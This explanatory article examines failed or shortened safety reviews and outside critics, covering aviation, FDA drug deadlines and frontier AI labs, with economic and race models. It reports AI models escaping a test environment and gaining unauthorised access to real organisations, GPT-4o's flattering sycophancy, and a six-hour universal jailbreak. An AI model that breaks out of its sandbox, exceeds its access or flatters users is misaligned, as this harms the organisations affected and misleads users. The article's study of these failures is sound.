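# Skipped safety reviews and late outside criticism in high-risk technology development

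## Safety reviews, outside critics and how their failures come to light

A safety review is a planned examination of whether a technology is safe enough to move to its next stage. Makers of aircraft, medicines, reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence routinely hold such reviews. Many also face outside critics, people or bodies the developer does not employ who judge its technology or conduct, whether or not it asked them to. Both safeguards fail in similar ways across industries. Developers have dropped reviews or cut them short to meet a date, and have asked outsiders for advice after making the main decisions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, examine disasters from Chernobyl to the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after engineers had warned against a cold-weather launch. They conclude that the hazards were typically well known beforehand.

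### What reviewers do at each stage

A risky technology usually passes through five stages: research, design, internal testing, release and use at scale. At the research stage, reviewers ask whether the experiments could hurt anyone. For instance, before anyone grows a virus, a biosafety committee decides how tightly the laboratory must contain it. Design reviewers work from drawings and assumptions. They list what could go wrong and look for safeguards while a change still requires little more than a new drawing. During internal testing, reviewers compare measured results with limits the developer set earlier and ask whether the tests resembled real use. At release, somebody must use these findings to decide whether to approve the technology, reject it or approve it with conditions.

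Products need further safety reviews once they are widely used, because testing before release is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand trials, but is almost certain to appear in the first million uses. After release, reviewers track complaints, accidents and modifications, and judge whether the developer should restrict or recall the product.

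Without hold points, reviewers can advise a project but not stop it. A hold point is a stage that development may not pass until the developer has met stated safety conditions.

The sequence is less clear for software. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, may use a model internally without ever releasing it. They add that a correct finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters the system.

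### Four ways a review fails

A hypothetical company that makes passenger lifts has designed a new emergency brake. It omits a review if the purchasing department switches to a cheaper brake pad after the design review and nobody examines the new pad. It shortens a review if the plan calls for six weeks of load tests but the engineers stop after nine days because the building's owner wants to open on the first of the month. Management overrules a review if the engineers test for the full six weeks, report that the brake slips when wet and recommend a delay, but the managing director ships the lift anyway. The company grades itself if the team that designed the brake also picks the tests, runs them and signs the certificate.

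These failures leave different traces. An overruled review leaves a written warning, which probably helps explain why such warnings figure so heavily in famous cases. If a review was omitted, an investigator has to notice that it is missing. A self-graded review can look perfect on paper and may even reach the right result, but nobody else can tell whether it did.

Real cases often combine these failures. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, which combines shortening with self-grading. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the AI industry's habits. Where reviews lack that power, management can proceed without overruling anyone.

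### Who the outsiders are

An invited adviser, such as an ethicist on a company panel, gives an opinion at the developer's request. An evaluator runs tests or checks arguments under an agreement with the developer. Some evaluators take no fee, but they still need the developer's permission. In the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, an auditor is a qualified party that systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A regulator acts under law. An uninvited critic can only speak out. The standard example is Ralph Nader, who published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. He attacked the car industry's view that crashes were isolated events caused by reckless drivers.

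Four questions help in judging a safety review or an outside critic: when did the critic come in (timing), what did the developer allow the critic to see and test (access), how free was the critic from the developer's control over pay, appointment, scope and publication (independence), and could the critic delay or stop a decision, or only advise on it (authority)? The usual answers are roughly as follows, though individual arrangements vary a good deal.

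| Outsider | Timing | Access | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited adviser | When the developer asks | What the developer chooses to show | Weak: the developer appoints and may pay | None |
| Hired evaluator | Around release | Non-public material, under contract | Partial: the developer controls access | None, unless the developer has agreed to it |
| Auditor | At set intervals, or before a certificate | Records, staff and systems | Partial: the company under audit usually pays | Can withhold a certificate or a clean opinion |
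| Regulator | Where the law says | What the law lets it demand | Stronger, though it may rely on the developer's expertise | Can refuse or withdraw approval |
| Uninvited critic | Mostly after release | Public information and leaks | Strong | None directly |

An outside critic can have good access to evidence but receive it too late to influence a release. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version and other material, but by the time of METR's March review the public had been using the model for weeks. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, called several of the supporting claims weak, and added that it would have been less confident without those weeks of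 use free of major incidents. The reviewers therefore gained evidence because they were late, but could no longer influence the release. This is a small instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. In its original review of a separate Anthropic argument, about models automating research and development, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such an opinion may lower readers' confidence, but it does not take a model off sale.

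An evaluator's independence can depend on access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers grant deep access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. An evaluator who accepts no fee may still want access next time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to secure it, which is harder when the tests are costly and depend on privileged access. The terms can improve, as they did when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

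Taking part in a safety evaluation is weak evidence of control over it or over the technology's release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several national AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, prepared test data in Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper also covers, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never had more than partial independence. Power over a model's release is separate from control over its evaluation, and few evaluators in any country have it.

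Outside reviewers do not always need authority to improve safety. Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers then fixed safety problems the testers had found. This worked because the testers had access at the right time and the developers were willing to listen. Such goodwill has limits, however. Kroll and colleagues warn that criticism may be only for show, and leave the dangers as they were, if the critics depend on the developer, cannot see the evidence, can be punished for speaking out or have no say in what happens next.

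### How the failures become known

Outsiders rarely watch a review fail. They learn of it later, and what they learn depends on the route.

Public inquiries usually uncover the most. Commissioners can call witnesses, obtain documents and order tests, and they publish their reasoning. An international convention requires a state to open an inquiry when a foreign airliner crashes on its territory. For most other technologies, a government opens one only if it decides the harm was serious enough. Inquiries are therefore good for reconstructing a disaster but of little use for learning how often the same conduct did not end in disaster.

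Litigation can expose internal matters even when there has been no disaster, because each side may demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial in 2026. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by the internal board that examines risky releases. Few outsiders would otherwise have heard of the dispute. But lawyers choose their questions to win. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's side using testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company. Musk's lawyer also contended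 that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert on nonprofit boards called that unacceptable, but answered on the assumption that the lawyer would prove his facts. The jury sided with Altman, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) noted that Musk planned to appeal. A verdict on a lawsuit's claims does not settle whether a particular review took place, so the sworn statements are best read as evidence from interested people.

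Leaked documents are valuable because they were usually written before anyone knew the outcome, but they are incomplete, and the leaker chooses what to release. Insiders' accounts can fill some of the gaps. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reported that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, and that the team received about 1–2%. The same summary says that an independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's brief removal in 2023 produced no written report, so there is none to leak. People who pass on documents also take a risk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recalls reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

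*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports David Robinson's main charge, that the fault lay in OpenAI's culture and not in a missing rule. It also includes the company's reply that it keeps strengthening its practices. Because Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches, he can describe a pattern that no single document contains. But this is still one person's judgement, and a claim about culture is harder to check than a claim that a specific test did not happen.

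Companies' own incident reports can be fast and detailed, but the company decides what to investigate. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic judged the events closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

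In September, Anthropic revised its account. While gathering transcripts for the outside group METR, staff had found a batch that their first search missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models had believed. The first three incidents had come to light because of a rival's disclosure, so outsiders played a part in all four discoveries. Self-reporting is useful, but a company's first report may not include every incident.

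### Cases that ended badly, and readers who know the ending

Most knowledge of failed reviews comes from projects that went wrong. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then looking for the cause. The blog post *Selection bias* (2003) illustrates the problem with business books that study only successful risk-takers. To learn whether taking risks helps firms succeed, researchers also need to study cautious firms and risk-takers that failed.

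Accident reports alone cannot show whether shortened safety reviews are linked to a higher accident rate, because they leave out the projects that had no accident. Consider a hypothetical industry that has run 200 projects, five of which ended in accidents, four of them after a shortened review. If developers shortened 160 of the 200 reviews, the accident rate was 2.5% with either kind of review (4 in 160 shortened, 1 in 40 full). If they shortened only 40, the rate was 10% with a shortened review and about 0.6% with a full one.

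Failures that cause less harm are also less likely to be investigated, even though a near miss can teach as much as a death. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people descriptions of hospital incidents that differed only in what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at an average of 4.09 when the patient came to little or no harm and 4.73 when the patient died. They also held staff somewhat more responsible after a death (3.25 against 2.99). Experts in patient safety showed the same tendencies more weakly.

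Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students the passage gave no outcome, while for others it ended with a sentence that presented one of the four as true, often falsely. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds.

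Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changed which facts people thought were important, a result that matters more for anyone who reads accident reports. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after sharp reverses than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, an engineer's memo about a faulty seal looks more important after the rocket explodes. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Students told to answer as if they had not known the outcome still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

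It is less certain how much weight the 1975 experiment itself can bear. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. *Complexity in simulation-based education* counts over 800 articles in the wider literature, which covers court cases, medical diagnosis and accident investigation. The direction of the bias seems secure, but its size in any given inquiry is unknown. However, Lea and colleagues' participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever happened to the patient. All of them had read an investigator's list of contributing factors, which may make any incident look avoidable.

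A fair test would compare projects that shortened their safety reviews, both with and without accidents, to similar projects that completed theirs. Researchers would have to define "shortened" before looking at the outcomes, and judge it from schedules and test plans written at the time. The projects would need to match in hazard and in the developer's experience, because a firm that rushes its reviews may well lack money or skill too. The test would also need many projects, since accidents are rare and a small group could avoid them by chance.

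Most of the records needed for such a study are held by companies that nobody has had reason to sue or investigate. The Decoder reported in 2026 that METR had urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A complete log would include near misses, but investigating only the worst incidents would reintroduce some selection bias. Until such records exist, someone reading about a single case can at least ask how many other warnings the same people received and what happened to the projects those warnings concerned.

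## Commercial pressure and shortened safety reviews

Production pressure is pressure from deadlines, revenue or rivals to move ahead before the safety work is done. It is the usual explanation for a shortened safety review. Even without the greed or carelessness that critics often blame, a developer that assesses the risks honestly and accurately can stop testing much too early, because it bears all of the losses from delay but only part of the harm.

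### When it pays to stop testing

An illustration with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose a product may contain one serious fault. Before testing, the chance of the fault is p. Testers find it at a steady rate k, and the developer repairs whatever they find, so after t weeks the chance that the product still has an undetected fault is p·e^(-kt). If the fault reaches the public it causes a loss L. The developer bears a share s of that loss, through compensation, repairs and lost customers, while users and bystanders bear the rest. Each week of delay costs the developer c. Its total expected cost is therefore

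s·L·p·e^(-kt) + c·t

Testing for longer shrinks the first term and raises the second. The developer's cost is lowest at the moment when a little more testing would save it exactly as much as the delay costs, which is when k·p·s·L·e^(-kt) = c. Solving for t gives the stopping time:

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p·s·L/c)

Suppose p is 0.2, L is $10 billion, and each week of delay costs $50 million. Suppose also that k is 0.5, so each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. A developer that bears the whole loss (s = 1) tests for about 6 weeks and releases the product with a 1% chance of a serious fault, while one that bears a tenth of the loss (s = 0.1) tests for about 1.4 weeks and releases it with a 10% chance.

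A second week of testing would cut the chance of a fault from about 12% to 7%, which lowers the expected loss by roughly $480 million. The first developer counts all of that saving and keeps testing. The second counts only $48 million of it, slightly less than the week costs, so it stops before the week ends. Continuing to six weeks would cost the second developer another $230 million and prevent $900 million in expected losses, but only $90 million of those losses would be its own.

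Production pressure raises c, the cost of a week's delay. This pressure can come from a launch date, an impatient investor or a rival about to release something similar. Race models, discussed in "Competition between developers", explain why rivals put this pressure on each other.

| Share of loss borne (s) | Cost of a week's delay (c) | Weeks of testing | Chance of a fault at release |
|---|---|---|---|
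| 1 | $50 million | 6.0 | 1% |
| 1 | $200 million | 3.2 | 4% |
| 0.1 | $50 million | 1.4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | $100 million | 0 | 20% |

Optimism has the same effect as bearing a small share of the loss, because the formula depends only on the product of the estimated chance of a fault, p, and the developer's share of the loss, s. A developer that would bear the entire loss but believes the initial chance of a fault is 2%, when it is really 20%, also stops after 1.4 weeks and leaves a 10% risk. An outsider could not tell from the schedule whether the developer was too optimistic or bore only a small share of the loss.

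The model leaves out the public's loss when a useful product, most obviously a medicine, is late, so six weeks may be too long from society's point of view. It also leaves out that developers can repair some products after release, which lowers L, and can pay for faster testing. If k doubles, the developer with s = 0.1 still stops at 1.4 weeks but leaves a 5% risk instead of 10%, so a short review is not necessarily worse. The least realistic assumption is probably that testing finds faults at a steady rate. Real tests are designed to find particular faults. If nobody has written a test for a fault, k for that fault is close to zero and extra weeks do very little to find it.

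### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Testing whether time pressure weakens safety reviews requires many similar decisions, including ones that turned out well. Drug regulators have made thousands, and they record both the date of each approval and the harm that patients and doctors later report. Their reviewers do not sell the drugs, so these records are evidence about deadlines more than about profit.

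Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews by target dates. For years these were six months for priority applications and ten for standard ones. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

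Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA challenged the data in the same journal and argued that the finding did not hold up. Carpenter's team reran the analysis with corrections and stood by its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a longer review would have caught anything. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority review or an initial boxed warning had more serious problems later, but that few other easily quantified factors in the review file predicted them. They concluded that such problems may not be avoidable with current review data. If so, k in the illustration would be very low. Earlier, *Black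 Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, had found no statistically significant change in the rate of black-box warnings after the 1992 law. Nardinelli co-authored both papers, though that is no reason to dismiss them. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* also doesn't settle whether reviews were worse in the final weeks before a deadline, because they could have been even if reviews were just as safe on average after the law.

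Among novel medicines, later safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent for those approved near a regulatory deadline, but less than half as frequent for those that passed review in under 200 days. Quick reviews of straightforward drugs seem to be fine, but problems arise when reviewers hurry to finish a difficult review.

The largest study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), examines deadlines that no law imposes. It covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, and they rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. The FDA's reporting year ends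 in September and none of these agencies appears to have a formal December quota, so Cohen, Gurun and Li attribute the surge to "desk-clearing", the wish to start the new year without a backlog.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. In this comparison, the European result is statistically strong, while the American result is significant only at the 10% level. Cohen and colleagues also found that December drugs did worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

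Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, either chemically or in what they targeted in the body, so agencies do not seem to save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Nor did companies appear to time their submissions so that dangerous drugs came up for decision in December, since drugs due for a decision that month had no more adverse effects than others. A remaining weakness is that the findings rely on reports of adverse effects, and a popular drug collects more reports because more people take it. The American results held after controlling for how widely patients used each drug, but under-reporting is harder to correct.

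The authors estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals by about 1,200 reports per drug, taking 20% of the result as excess and counting 7.6% of the excess as deaths. This assumes that the drug caused each reported death, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The authors note that they could not measure the benefits to patients who got a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, laxer reviews might do more good than harm, though that would be an odd reason to relax them only in December. The authors suggest that agencies cap the number of approvals in any month at twice the recent average, or re-examine December's approvals in January.

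The reviewers in this study had no competitors and no financial stake in an approval, yet a deadline alone was apparently enough to affect their review. AI companies face competition and have revenue at stake in addition to deadlines.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House it would test new models for safety before release, and later that year it announced a "preparedness" team to measure catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first major model to go through the new process. According to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set the May date, and the testers squeezed the evaluations into one week although some employees complained. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the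 *Post*'s three anonymous sources said.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had rehearsed for weeks so that evaluators in several cities could begin as soon as the model was ready. He had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. But he conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again."

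The week covered only the catastrophic-risk tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside "red teamers" (people who try to make a model misbehave) worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Other testing therefore started long before the launch, and some of it continued for weeks afterward.

The party invitation is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests, because even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass, and companies book rooms in advance. The fallback plan matters more. With an approved substitute ready, OpenAI could have kept its launch date despite a bad result, which lowers c, the loss from taking a warning seriously. However, the company's Safety Advisory Group, which receives the risk scores and advises the leadership, learned in advance that it would have little time to study the results, so the tests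 could finish on schedule without leaving enough time to consider them.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes one who called this reckless. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework for severe risks.

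The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI was testing a new kind of product in 2023 and had to invent many of its methods. Automated tests can now cover in days what once took people much longer, and by the arithmetic above, a higher k can justify a shorter review. But the same arithmetic also gives a shorter review when delay becomes more expensive, and OpenAI had far more competition by 2025. Better tools and competition probably both shortened the reviews, but only OpenAI has the records that would show how much of the saved time came from the tools.

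### The update that users liked

Later that month OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this pattern sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

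OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company reported that the updated model had done well on its standard automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of users who have the old one. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them identified sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no release test for it, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

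OpenAI had good test results but also a vague unease about the model. It released the model on the strength of the results, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B tests were particularly unsuited to detecting this fault because they measure whether people like a model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. If so, user approval helped cause the fault and was then treated as a reason to release the model.

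This case differs from the one-week test of 2024, to which critics often compare it. OpenAI mentioned no deadline or rival in its account, and running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good results. Management overruled a warning here, though a vague one, and the commercial pressure, if there was any, affected the choice of what to measure. A company that judges quality mainly by user satisfaction will tend to miss faults that users like.

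The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. The first promise is the most demanding, since managers would have to hold back a product that users have shown they want, based only on a colleague's judgement.

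Supporters of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive versions and correcting problems found in use, can fairly say that it worked here because OpenAI noticed the fault and removed it within days. The practice works less well when the harm is irreversible or the people affected do not notice it. Monday's correction would have done little, for example, for someone the model had encouraged to stop taking a medicine that weekend.

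### Late reports and short access

Outsiders judge a company's safety review mostly from what it publishes, which may come out late even if the testing was done on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. The company called the release experimental and said that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation later. When the report appeared, critics complained that it had too little detail for anyone to check the results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Until the report came out, the public had to rely on Google's assurance that its testing was sufficient, although the delay does not prove that Google tested too little.

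Outside testers' schedules are a better measure of how long reviews now take. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research and the blogger only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also omits the many models for which no company or tester disclosed a duration.

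| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. GPT-5 came closest to that in this group, and the others fell well short. Testing time did not decline steadily across the five, and different testers do different work, but about a week seems to be normal.

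Outside testers who get too little time with a model may have nothing useful to report. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a technique for getting round the model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly.

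Outside testers often get only brief access to models, but in some respects that access has become deeper. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning text, according to METR (2026). This kind of access helps testers work faster, which partly makes up for a short schedule, but it does not make them more independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve what METR published.

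Companies could relieve the pressure by separating safety reviews from product launches. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, than the current practice of assessing each model at release. If no launch depends on the result, extending a review by a week does the company very little harm. However, regular assessments may miss a fault specific to a model released between them.

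### Making the developer pay

The illustration suggests that a direct remedy is to raise s, the developer's share. Liability law does this by making a developer compensate the people it harms. Under negligence, those people must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Either way, the prospect of paying compensation ought to make a longer review worthwhile. In the illustration, if liability raised the developer's share from a tenth to a half, testing would lengthen from 1.4 weeks to 4.6 and the chance of a fault at release would fall from 10% to 2%.

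Some plaintiffs have alleged in lawsuits that OpenAI cut short its safety review of GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety work on GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. They are suing for product liability and negligence, and seek damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. Seven more suits filed in California that November repeated the allegation about the week of testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

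That defence shows how hard it can be to prove causation. A plaintiff must link a particular company decision to a particular harm, often when there are other possible causes, and the company holds most of the evidence. Even if the one-week test happened as the plaintiffs describe, they would still have to persuade a court that a fuller review would have found the fault and that OpenAI would have fixed it. The harder this is to prove, the smaller s becomes. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to pay for only half the harm.

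European law now partly eases the burden of proof. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* tested two measures on damage from generative AI, a revised Product Liability Directive and a draft AI Liability Directive. The European Commission has since withdrawn the draft. The revised directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

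Rules of evidence cannot make a developer pay more than it owns. A developer with $1 billion in assets that causes $10 billion in harm can pay for only a tenth of it, so its expected share of the loss cannot rise above 0.1 however strict the law is. If its victims could also prove their case only half the time, the share would be 0.05, and with the other numbers in the illustration the developer would do no testing. This limit applies to the worst disasters, which are the ones a review most needs to prevent. Legislators can make companies buy insurance, which turns part of a possible future loss into a premium payable now, but insurers have little experience to help them price a catastrophe that has never happened.

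Economists disagree about how much liability can achieve, and in one case the same economists have reached different conclusions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models developers who release algorithms with uncertain side effects. In the version revised in January 2024, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best possible outcome when tests were cheap, even for companies that could not pay for all the harm they might do. This fits the illustration, because the rule requires the test that a developer with a small s would skip, and liability gives the developer some reason to act on the result.

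By May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles had changed their emphasis. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that developers and regulators may disagree about the risk, and that a regulator cannot observe what a developer really expects. A tax on harm then falls short of the best outcome. This is the problem of the sincere optimist, who would pay for all the damage and still stops testing after 1.4 weeks. Their new proposal relies less on prices. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to decide whether the algorithm should be released publicly or withdrawn.

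## Competition between developers

The developer in the stopping-time illustration lost a fixed amount for each week of delay. When a rival is working on a similar product, that amount depends on what the rival does. If one company shortens its tests, the other loses more by waiting, so it has a reason to shorten its own. Both may end up testing less than either would like, without gaining an advantage over each other. Critics and companies both call this a race to the bottom.

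### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

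A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

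s = µ/(e·n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two teams compete, with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%, and its payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's payoff drops to about 0.41, so it has reason to cut its own precautions. The cuts stop when both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with complete safety, but half of all races now end in disaster.

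The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

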